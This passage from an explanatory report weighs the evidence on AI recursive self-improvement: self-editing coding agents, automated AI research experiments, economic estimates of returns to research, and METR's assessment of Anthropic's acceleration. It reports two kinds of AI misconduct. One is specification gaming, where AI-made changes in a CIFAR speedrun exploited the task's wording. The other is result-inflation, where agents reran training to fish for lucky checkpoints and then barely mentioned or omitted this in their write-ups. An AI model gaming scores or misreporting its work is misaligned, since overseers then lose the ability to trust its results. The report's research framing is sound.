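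1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the first round's error. Small language models trained on children's stories showed the same contrast, as did models that generate molecules and images.

The collapse in the first experiment therefore came largely from training each model only on its predecessor's output. Keeping the real data prevents a decline, but neither experiment produced a model better than one trained on the real data alone.

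Newer loops add feedback from outside. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduces SDPO, a method for tasks such as coding, where a failed attempt often produces an error message. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the final score. In SDPO, the model also uses the message to work out what it should have written, acting as its own teacher. According to *Denser ≠ Better* (July 2026), SDPO can speed up specialisation in one field, but it does not prevent the model from forgetting earlier skills, and performance can collapse on unfamiliar kinds of task. This weakness comes from training only on the model's own attempts, and a developer could try to correct it by mixing in other data.

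### Agents that rewrite their own code

The coding agent in Zhang, Hu and colleagues' *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) began as a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a simple program that let it run commands and edit files. Each round had four steps:

1. The system picked an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. A second language model read the records of that agent's failures and proposed one improvement.
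3. The agent made the change in its own code.
4. A benchmark scored the new agent, which joined the archive if it could still edit code.

The experimenters used the benchmarks SWE-bench, which consists of real software problems, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions with one feature removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
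| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Only the latest agent kept | 23% | 14% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |

*Share of tasks solved by the best agent after the search.*

In the third row, the original agent makes every change, so better agents never help to design their successors. That version still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench. The remaining 11 points are the best estimate of what recursion contributed, and they suggest a real but modest feedback loop.

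The version with a fixed improver made early gains that soon tapered off. The full system's run ended after 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have gained more.

Part of the final score depended on the underlying model, which stayed fixed during the run. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the finished agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, while the starting agent solved 19%. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot with another model, o3-mini, transferred much less well, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Some of its improvements may therefore have compensated for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

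A later experiment changed the evidence that an agent sees before it edits itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and its early descendants, each edit responds to one failed attempt at one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) also lets the agent compare its attempts at two different tasks, or its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another branch of the archive. Both methods used the same model, the same starting agent and the same budget of 200 evaluations and 24 edits. On 60 Polyglot tasks, the older method raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9% and the new one raised it to 93.2%, so 77.9% was not the limit of what that model could achieve.

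The agent that scored 93.2% on Polyglot left only about four tasks unsolved, so the benchmark can't show much further progress. Gains were smaller on harder benchmarks. On a sample from SWE-bench Pro, which uses larger software projects, the same agent solved 26.7% of tasks, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent. The older method's agent solved only 13.3%, which was worse than the starting agent. Liu and colleagues could do only a few repeated runs, so the exact size of these differences is uncertain.

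### Faster code and faster training

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applied a similar search to the software that trains AI. Google's Gemini models proposed changes to a program, an automatic test scored each version, and the best versions became the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve made one important kernel in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. It also sped up a widely used routine for attention, the operation by which a language model relates words to one another, by up to 32.5%.

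Making the kernel 23% faster reduced total training time by only 1%, which is an example of Amdahl's law. A 23% increase in speed cuts the kernel's running time by about 19%. If that saves 1% of the total, the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version could have saved no more than that. Repeated work on this kernel would therefore soon reach a plateau, but that would not be evidence of a limit on improvements to the rest of the training process. Gemini did help to train Gemini, but a 1% saving is unlikely to have made the next round of research noticeably faster.

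Other searches try to shorten the whole training run. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released autoresearch. It has an AI agent edit the training code of a small language model, train the model for five minutes and keep the change if the model predicts text better. An agent can try about a hundred changes overnight. Karpathy reported that two days of searching found about 20 improvements that also worked on a model with twice as many layers. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by about 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

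For comparison, Muon, a training method that people developed in 2024, cut the time by 21% on a similar public contest, the nanoGPT speedrun. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* counts Muon among the deep contributions to that contest, all of which came from people, and lists four recent improvements made with the help of AI. It also describes a kernel that AI wrote for AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes. The kernel ran more than 15% faster than the best human version. The engineers who set the task thought its strategy was similar to that of the best human entries but better executed.

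Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested several models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps. The baseline took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. In earlier experiments the agents had struggled to produce new ideas, possibly because they concentrated on changes that people had already submitted, so this time Prime Intellect removed their internet access. None found a fundamentally new method, but Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models at choosing experiments, carrying them out and interpreting noisy results. The weaker agents therefore plateaued because of their own limitations and not because of the task, though the contest cannot show where better models would plateau.

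Apparent progress can also be false. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on a single chip. An audit found that some of the AI-made changes exploited the wording of the task without achieving its purpose. A loop that selects for a score will keep such changes unless somebody notices them. Reports of success also need care because people are more likely to publicise the cases that worked, as METR (2026) warns about AI's contributions to AI research.

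### Open-ended research

All these loops were designed to improve a numerical score, but much AI research begins without one. Two studies in 2026 tested whether agents could do more of the research process themselves.

In October 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye) reported an experiment by Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Their results were compared with those of SDPO, a human-designed method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain but made training much slower, and correcting for the slowdown reduced the figure to 15%. The method also seemed to be copied from earlier work. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

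Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from lucky ones. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's left them out. Human researchers had to check everything, which reduces the time such agents can save.

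Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to reconstruct it, but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 fell short of the original result even when the researchers gave it the paper. This suggests that the models had trouble implementing ideas as well as coming up with them. A fundamental limit is an unlikely explanation, since people had already found the method and made it work.

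*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in the character of the data given to a certain kind of model. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 worth of model use for each question, plus chips for experiments. One author from each original paper then graded the result as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

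The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents started with hypotheses similar to the human authors', but they discarded the ambitious ones after small, weak tests and never started over. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches in 14 hours, rejected them all, and spent much of the remaining time writing a paper arguing that no solution of that kind existed. Both agents used less than half of their model-use budget. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts, often for the same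 reasons as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats.

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether the agents' software caused the failures. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool and saw most of the same failures, although this agent used up its whole budget in just over two days. They had also asked Fable 5 to improve the original software after some trial runs. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, much as the research agents did, and fixed none of the main problems. Extra reasoning did help, since trial runs without it had produced papers too poor to send to the experts.

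The evidence therefore suggests that the models of mid-2026 have weak research judgement, but it cannot show how long that weakness will last. Two papers are a tiny sample, the graders knew that an AI had written the work, and some members of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Anthropic had also restricted Fable 5's abilities in AI research, so the team could not test the company's strongest model as a researcher. Kirgis and colleagues add that a takeoff might not require this kind of research if measurable tasks account for enough of AI progress.

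### Whether gains build on one another

*What Improves, Who Drives It* points out that an agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing further improvements. One successful round of improvement is therefore not enough to make the process recursive. Experimenters have to test the improver separately to find out whether it has become better at producing improvements.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine. In the original system, a human-written procedure that the agent could not alter turned its failures into instructions for the next change. The new system can edit that procedure along with the rest of the agent's program. It gained about as much as the original on Polyglot, and it also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for training robots. In the process, it developed a lasting memory and a way to track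 which changes had worked.

The experimenters then moved the evolved program to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. It was still good at generating better agents, and nearly all of this advantage came from the part that makes improvements rather than the part that does the tasks. Gains also accumulated across runs. This is direct evidence that an AI system can become better at improving AI systems. Zhang and colleagues say it does not establish self-accelerating progress, because the underlying models, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parent agents all stayed fixed.

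AI systems do not always learn well from experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, and reports little evidence that they learned from their mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues cite a result from this game in which three leading models kept notes on what they had learned but did not improve over 30 attempts. Chen and colleagues mention a similar problem in automated research, known as "scientific amnesia", where results improve from one project to the next but the system gains no lasting knowledge of method. The models in the board game may have plateaued because their weights stayed fixed. A company could instead train a model on its past attempts.

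The largest fixed part in all the agent experiments is the model itself. Zhang and colleagues designed the Darwin Gödel Machine to allow an agent to rewrite the code that trains its own model, but left this for future work because training is so expensive. The closest anyone has come in practice was in July 2026, when OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes this as a feedback loop, but it was a single round, and Luna is less capable than Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates both models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. To test whether improvements compound, researchers would need to have a model train a more capable successor, then measure whether that successor was better at training the next one.

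## What the record of AI progress shows

The outcome in the growth models depends on a few numbers, such as the return to research and how easily extra labour can replace experiments. Economists have begun to estimate these numbers from past progress. In November 2026, METR added an outside measurement of how fast one leading company was improving its models.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

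The best-known historical evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues published in 2020. They compared growth in measures of progress from several fields, such as crop yields and the number of transistors on a chip, with growth in the research effort behind them. Effort nearly always had to rise just to keep progress steady. By the 2010s, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

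The 18-fold rise in chip research effort over four decades is weaker evidence against a takeoff than it sounds, because it amounts to only about 7% a year, while chip density grew by about 35% a year. The return to research is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, so for chips it was about 5, far above the threshold of one. For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply a return of only about a third. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but the returns differ by more than a factor of ten, so the return for AI algorithms has to be estimated from data on AI.

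Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they estimate how much of the rise in capability came from more computing power and credit the rest to better algorithms. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues applied this method to language models published between 2012 and 2023. They found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 3 each year, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 5.3.

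Later estimates vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite one of 3.5-fold a year and another, by Ho in 2026, of tenfold. Both cover the whole process of making a model, including training after the initial stage. Hans Gundlach and colleagues give lower estimates of 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs and 1.5-fold for small ones. They tested individual innovations in small models and could explain less than a hundredfold of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's 2024 method implied for 2012 to 2023. Most of the missing gain came from the move to the transformer architecture, which helps more as models get larger.

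If chips stopped growing, the lower figures might therefore be the better guide. But a simple check on a small model gives a higher rate. The time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Calculating the return to research also requires the growth rate of research effort. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, the return is one, which is exactly the threshold for an explosion in the simplest model.

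This calculation assumes that progress is steady, which may no longer be true. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If that share is now large, research effort is growing much faster than threefold, and the same progress would imply a lower return on that effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume the share is still small, because companies do not publish what they spend on each input.

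### Whether labour can replace experiments

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour and computing power substitute for each other in AI research. Their data covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and contained 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

Their method relies on prices. As computing power gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use more computing power per researcher. It will shift a lot if the two are good substitutes and only a little if they are complements. In the model,

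ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant,

where K is computing power for research, L is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of computing power. The slope is the elasticity of substitution, σ. With a σ of 0.5, halving the relative price of computing power would lead companies to use 1.4 times as much of it per employee. With the value that Whitfill and Wu estimated, 2.58, they would use six times as much. That makes labour and computing power strong substitutes, which leaves room for an explosion.

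The other version of their model counts experiments near the scale of the largest models instead of raw computing power. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, the inputs would be perfect complements, and adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

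The same record can support opposite conclusions about whether computing power and research labor can replace each other, depending on how the price of computing is measured. The price of a unit of computing power fell steeply relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, which is the expected pattern when one input can replace the other. But the largest models grew so fast that the cost of a single experiment near their scale rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies spent a growing share on something that was becoming more expensive, so they probably could not do without it.

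Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions. Adding the size of training runs to the equation changed the answer, which should not have happened if the simpler version were right. But the data for the other version are worse. They had no record of how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio that a news report had given for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is an input whose effect they wanted to measure.

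Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing and final training runs used 10%. A wrong ratio could distort the results only if it changed over time, and nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

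Better evidence would require an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and computing power each team gets, possibly using AI agents as the labour. A cheaper option would be for companies to ask research managers how much faster their teams could progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Calibrating the feedback loop

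Cunningham and colleagues combine the available numbers to ask whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

(return to research) × (rise in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1.

The 6.5 comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute goes with about 15 more points, or 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equivalent increase in compute would.

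One more point therefore takes about 15% more effective compute (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15). With a return of one and a fixed supply of chips, research effort must also rise by about 15% per point to keep progress steady. If a model that is one point better raises effort by more than that, each point arrives sooner than the last without outside help. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Under these assumptions, that gain would be enough to keep Anthropic's progress steady if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15% more productive.

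Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not shown that AI made engineers faster overall. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

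The fourfold figure is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* notes that, taken literally, it means Anthropic would be as well off if its technical staff had no AI but could each work four hours for every hour that passed. The essay considers this very unlikely. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) in the spring estimated that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Such estimates can even be wrong about whether AI helps. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster.

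Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025, though Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated what the figure would imply if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. In every standard economic model he tried, a researcher's total output would have more than doubled, although some of his colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

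Even an accurate figure for staff would overstate the gain in research effort, because research effort also depends on computing power. If labour and computing power have equal weight in a Cobb–Douglas function, quadrupling labour alone only doubles research effort, a gain of 4% per point.

But the recent gain may be higher than the average over the whole period. If AI made no difference to research during the first eight points and the entire fourfold gain came in the last eight, the recent gain would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the effect has grown, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

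The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate of algorithmic progress used to calculate it. The table gives the threshold for each estimate, assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Return to research | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest runs | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
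| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| Ho, 2026, whole process | 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

Based on Ho's latest figure, an effect of 9% per point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably too weak to sustain acceleration now but appears to be strengthening, and that their model does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

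### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All these estimates use public data, but a company may use its best models internally for months before anyone else can test them. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, drew on internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the company's use of AI.

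METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

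The result depends on how METR analysed the data, and other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic's benchmarks are also running out of difficult questions, which makes recent gains harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report the same problem with METR's own tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

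Including unreleased models strengthens the evidence that AI progress has accelerated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. The scores of internal models fit that pattern poorly, and adding the latest of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

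*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis, argued that the acceleration was a single jump. It suggested that Mythos Preview may have used more computing power than Anthropic's usual trend implies, in which case progress would slow again once computing power returned to trend. METR saw the company's training figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That answers much of this objection, but it doesn't address the analysis's other suggestion, that Anthropic may optimise its models for the benchmarks it uses internally.

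METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered in late 2025. If that is right, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, but Anthropic's researchers told METR that there were "signs of life".

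AI's 80% share is in dispute. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but companies also use computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power. In his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so quadrupling both inputs quadruples progress, while quadrupling labour alone raises it only 2.1-fold. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share falls below half once the growth in computing power for experiments is counted. This matters for a takeoff because self-sustaining acceleration has to continue without extra chips.

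Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no obvious one that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the finding that bears most directly on whether a limit will soon take effect, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted the details.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but it says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

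There is some reason to trust METR's judgement. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though it does accept free use of their models. But METR needs the companies' consent for future access, and Bot Mutiny notes that METR has itself admitted that criticising redactions could put this access at risk. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

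Anthropic's internal estimate was similar. In a document released in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The agreement between the two organisations adds only a little evidence, because both used Anthropic's data.

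### Cotra's extrapolation

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) considers METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted version. She concludes in her subtitle that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

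Much of the argument concerns how large the effect on researchers must already be:

1. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If only algorithms have sped up, they must have sped up by more than the total, perhaps two to three times.
2. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has grown faster, its gain must be the square of the gain in algorithms, or four to nine times.
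3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes still more labour. Today's gain may therefore be about tenfold.

A tenfold gain would be like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from internal models, close to this estimate.

The compounding would resemble Solomonoff's halving times. Suppose, for illustration, that research starts at twice its old speed and doubles in speed each time it makes as much progress as used to take a year. The first doubling would take six months, the second three, and so on, so any number of doublings would fit within twelve months.

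The tenfold figure is much less certain than its match with the staff's reports suggests. If algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally to progress, doubling the overall rate of progress requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. Achieving that through labour alone takes nine times as much labour. An overall speed-up of 1.3, the low end of what METR considers plausible, requires only 2.6 times as much, while a speed-up of 3 requires 25 times as much. If Tadepalli is right that experiments grew too, the required increase in labour is smaller, because tripling both labour and computing power for experiments is enough to triple the rate of algorithmic progress.

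A large gain in labour also does not show that the gains will compound. Under Cunningham and colleagues' test, that depends on how much each further index point adds to total research effort. If experiments matter as much as labour, a tenfold gain in labour raises effort only about threefold, and the models have needed many index points to produce that tenfold gain. The evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, so research judgement could lag behind the index.

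### Naam's case for diminishing returns

Six weeks before METR published its assessment, Ramez Naam reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but no sudden leap to superintelligence. He argues that, on the best current data, the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research.

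He argues that keeping up the pace of AI progress has taken exponentially more resources, because each advance makes the next one harder to find. Better AI may therefore be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. He also argues that large figures for AI's contribution, such as the amount of code it writes, translate into much smaller gains in actual progress, and that real research is harder than the benchmarks used to measure it.

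Naam's estimate is far more pessimistic than Cunningham and colleagues' 9%, which would need to rise by only about two thirds to reach 15%. If the loop were five to ten times too weak, their other values would imply that research effort rose by only 1.5% to 3% per point, or 1.3- to 1.6-fold over the 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is lower than most of the productivity reports suggest, but it is not absurd, because those reports are unreliable and much of research effort consists of experiments.

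METR's assessment weakens another part of Naam's argument. He saw no sign of acceleration in the measured record, but METR later found one, partly in models that the public could not yet test. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less acceleration, with AI speeding up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data are needed. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published the essay, is undecided because the case depends on many assumptions. He also doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, since he expects AI to surpass people in most respects soon even without an explosion.

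### Why a doubling fits both a takeoff and a plateau

Cotra and Naam agree that ideas get harder to find and that AI must keep improving just to keep progress from slowing. They disagree about how much AI will accelerate progress. A doubling of speed cannot settle the disagreement, because it reflects all the help AI has given so far, whereas a takeoff depends on how much help the next improvement adds.

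A one-time boost to research from AI would speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose λ and β in the growth equation are both 0.6, which gives a return to research of one, and algorithmic efficiency had been tripling each year. If AI suddenly multiplies research effort a little over threefold, the growth rate doubles. If AI's boost then stays the same size while staff and chips keep growing as before, the growth rate is only 35% above its old level after one year and 15% above it after two. Anthropic's faster pace appears to have lasted for about a year, so AI's contribution has probably been growing. But it may have grown just fast enough to keep the pace doubled, in which case progress is faster than before but no longer accelerating.

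In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the self-improvement loop into stages and applies METR's findings to each. A moderate rise in the capabilities index produced a large rise in research labour, a much stronger effect than he had expected. The extra labour then sped up progress even though, as he understands it, computing power grew no faster than before. He takes this to rule out the strictest view of bottlenecks, that extra labour achieves little without more experiments. Progress also responded to research effort slightly more strongly than he had expected.

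A weaker bottleneck could still appear later. Suppose that labour and experiments have equal weight, the supply of experiments is fixed, and research effort has tripled. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, more labour could at most double research effort, so it could not explain the tripling. With an elasticity of 0.75, about 17 times as much labour would triple research effort, but even unlimited labour could raise it only eightfold. With an elasticity of one, nine times as much labour would triple it, and there is no upper limit. Faster progress alone is consistent with both of the last two cases, although one levels off and the other may not. If Tadepalli is right that computing power for experiments also grew faster, even an elasticity of 0.5 could fit the record.

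Davidson therefore expects full automation of AI research much sooner than he used to, but he is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. He thinks that question "could go either way". Even without an explosion, he expects automation to make progress two to three times as fast, a pace he believes society could not handle.

To distinguish the cases, researchers would need to know how fast algorithms have improved inside the companies, how much computing power went into experiments, and whether each new model speeds up research by more than the one before. Anthropic redacted some of the most relevant figures.

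## Why the limits remain unknown

Companies could settle part of the dispute between Cotra and Naam by publishing their data. But even perfect data would not show whether a fundamental limit could prevent a rapid takeoff, because such a limit would take effect at levels of capability that no system has reached.

### Projecting from a finite record

Suppose algorithmic efficiency, A, has risen 27-fold in three years, and two models fit the record. In one, returns increase slightly as A rises:

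dA/dt = 0.936 A^1.1.

In the other, growth slows towards a ceiling of 300:

dA/dt = 1.13 A (1 − A/300).

| Year | Increasing returns | Ceiling at 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 9.3 |
| 3 (today) | 27 | 27 |
| 4 | 109 | 70 |
| 5 | 550 | 146 |
| 6 | 3,800 | 224 |
| 8 | 1,000,000 | 290 |

Up to today, the two curves never differ by more than a fifth, and estimates of past algorithmic progress are far too imprecise to tell them apart. Yet the first curve reaches infinity before the end of year 11, while the second never passes 300.

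Better measurements could distinguish these two curves, but they could not settle the general question. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that whether growth becomes infinite depends on the whole relationship between capability and its rate of growth, including at levels of capability nobody has observed. Returns that are weak now could later become strong enough to make growth infinite, and strong returns could weaken enough to prevent it. Even a rising growth rate does not guarantee infinite growth. If capability grew by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year but would never become infinite.

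This argument is stronger against claims about infinity than against claims about a takeoff. If a takeoff means a thousandfold rise, only the next thousandfold stretch of the curve matters, and its beginning probably resembles the present. Ord therefore counts an elasticity above one as some evidence for an explosion and below one as some evidence against it. He would also look at how the elasticity has been changing and how far generation times could fall. The data are useful, but less so the further anyone extrapolates from them.

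### The choice of scale

Capability also has no agreed unit, and the choice of unit can change the shape of the progress curve. Chess players, for example, have Elo ratings, which measure playing strength on a logarithmic scale. If a program gains 50 points every year, its progress can correctly be called linear, because its rating rises by a constant amount, or exponential, because its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise by a third each year.

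AI agents raise the same problem. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) lists the longest tasks that leading models could do, measured by how long the tasks take people: about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and 6 hours in 2025. This growth is exponential when measured in minutes but steady when measured in doublings, at about three a year. A percentage scale can even make progress appear to slow. If a system goes from failing one task in 10 to one in 100 and then one in 1,000, its success rate rises by 9 percentage points and then by only 0.9.

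Some arguments for diminishing returns rely on such scales. El Louadi (2025) points out in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, although research spending rose almost fivefold. But no score can exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached it. Thorstad (2024) observes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in chess and Go. Those gains are measured in Elo points, and a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

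Thorstad's challenge also applies to anyone who predicts an AI a thousand times as intelligent as a person. They should explain what that number measures and why it would give the AI so much power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

The strength of a feedback loop does not depend on the scale used to measure capabilities. In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, one unit on the logarithmic scale of algorithmic efficiency adds 6.5 points to the capabilities index, and each point raises research effort by about 9%. With a return to research of one, the strength of the loop is 6.5 × 0.09, or about 0.6. If the index used points half the size, the number of points gained would double, the effect of each would halve, and the product would stay the same.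 Cunningham and colleagues can therefore test for self-sustaining acceleration without deciding how much capability a point represents. They cannot use such a test to determine the level at which AI becomes dangerous, or how to weigh progress in coding against a lack of progress elsewhere.

### Changing returns and missing data

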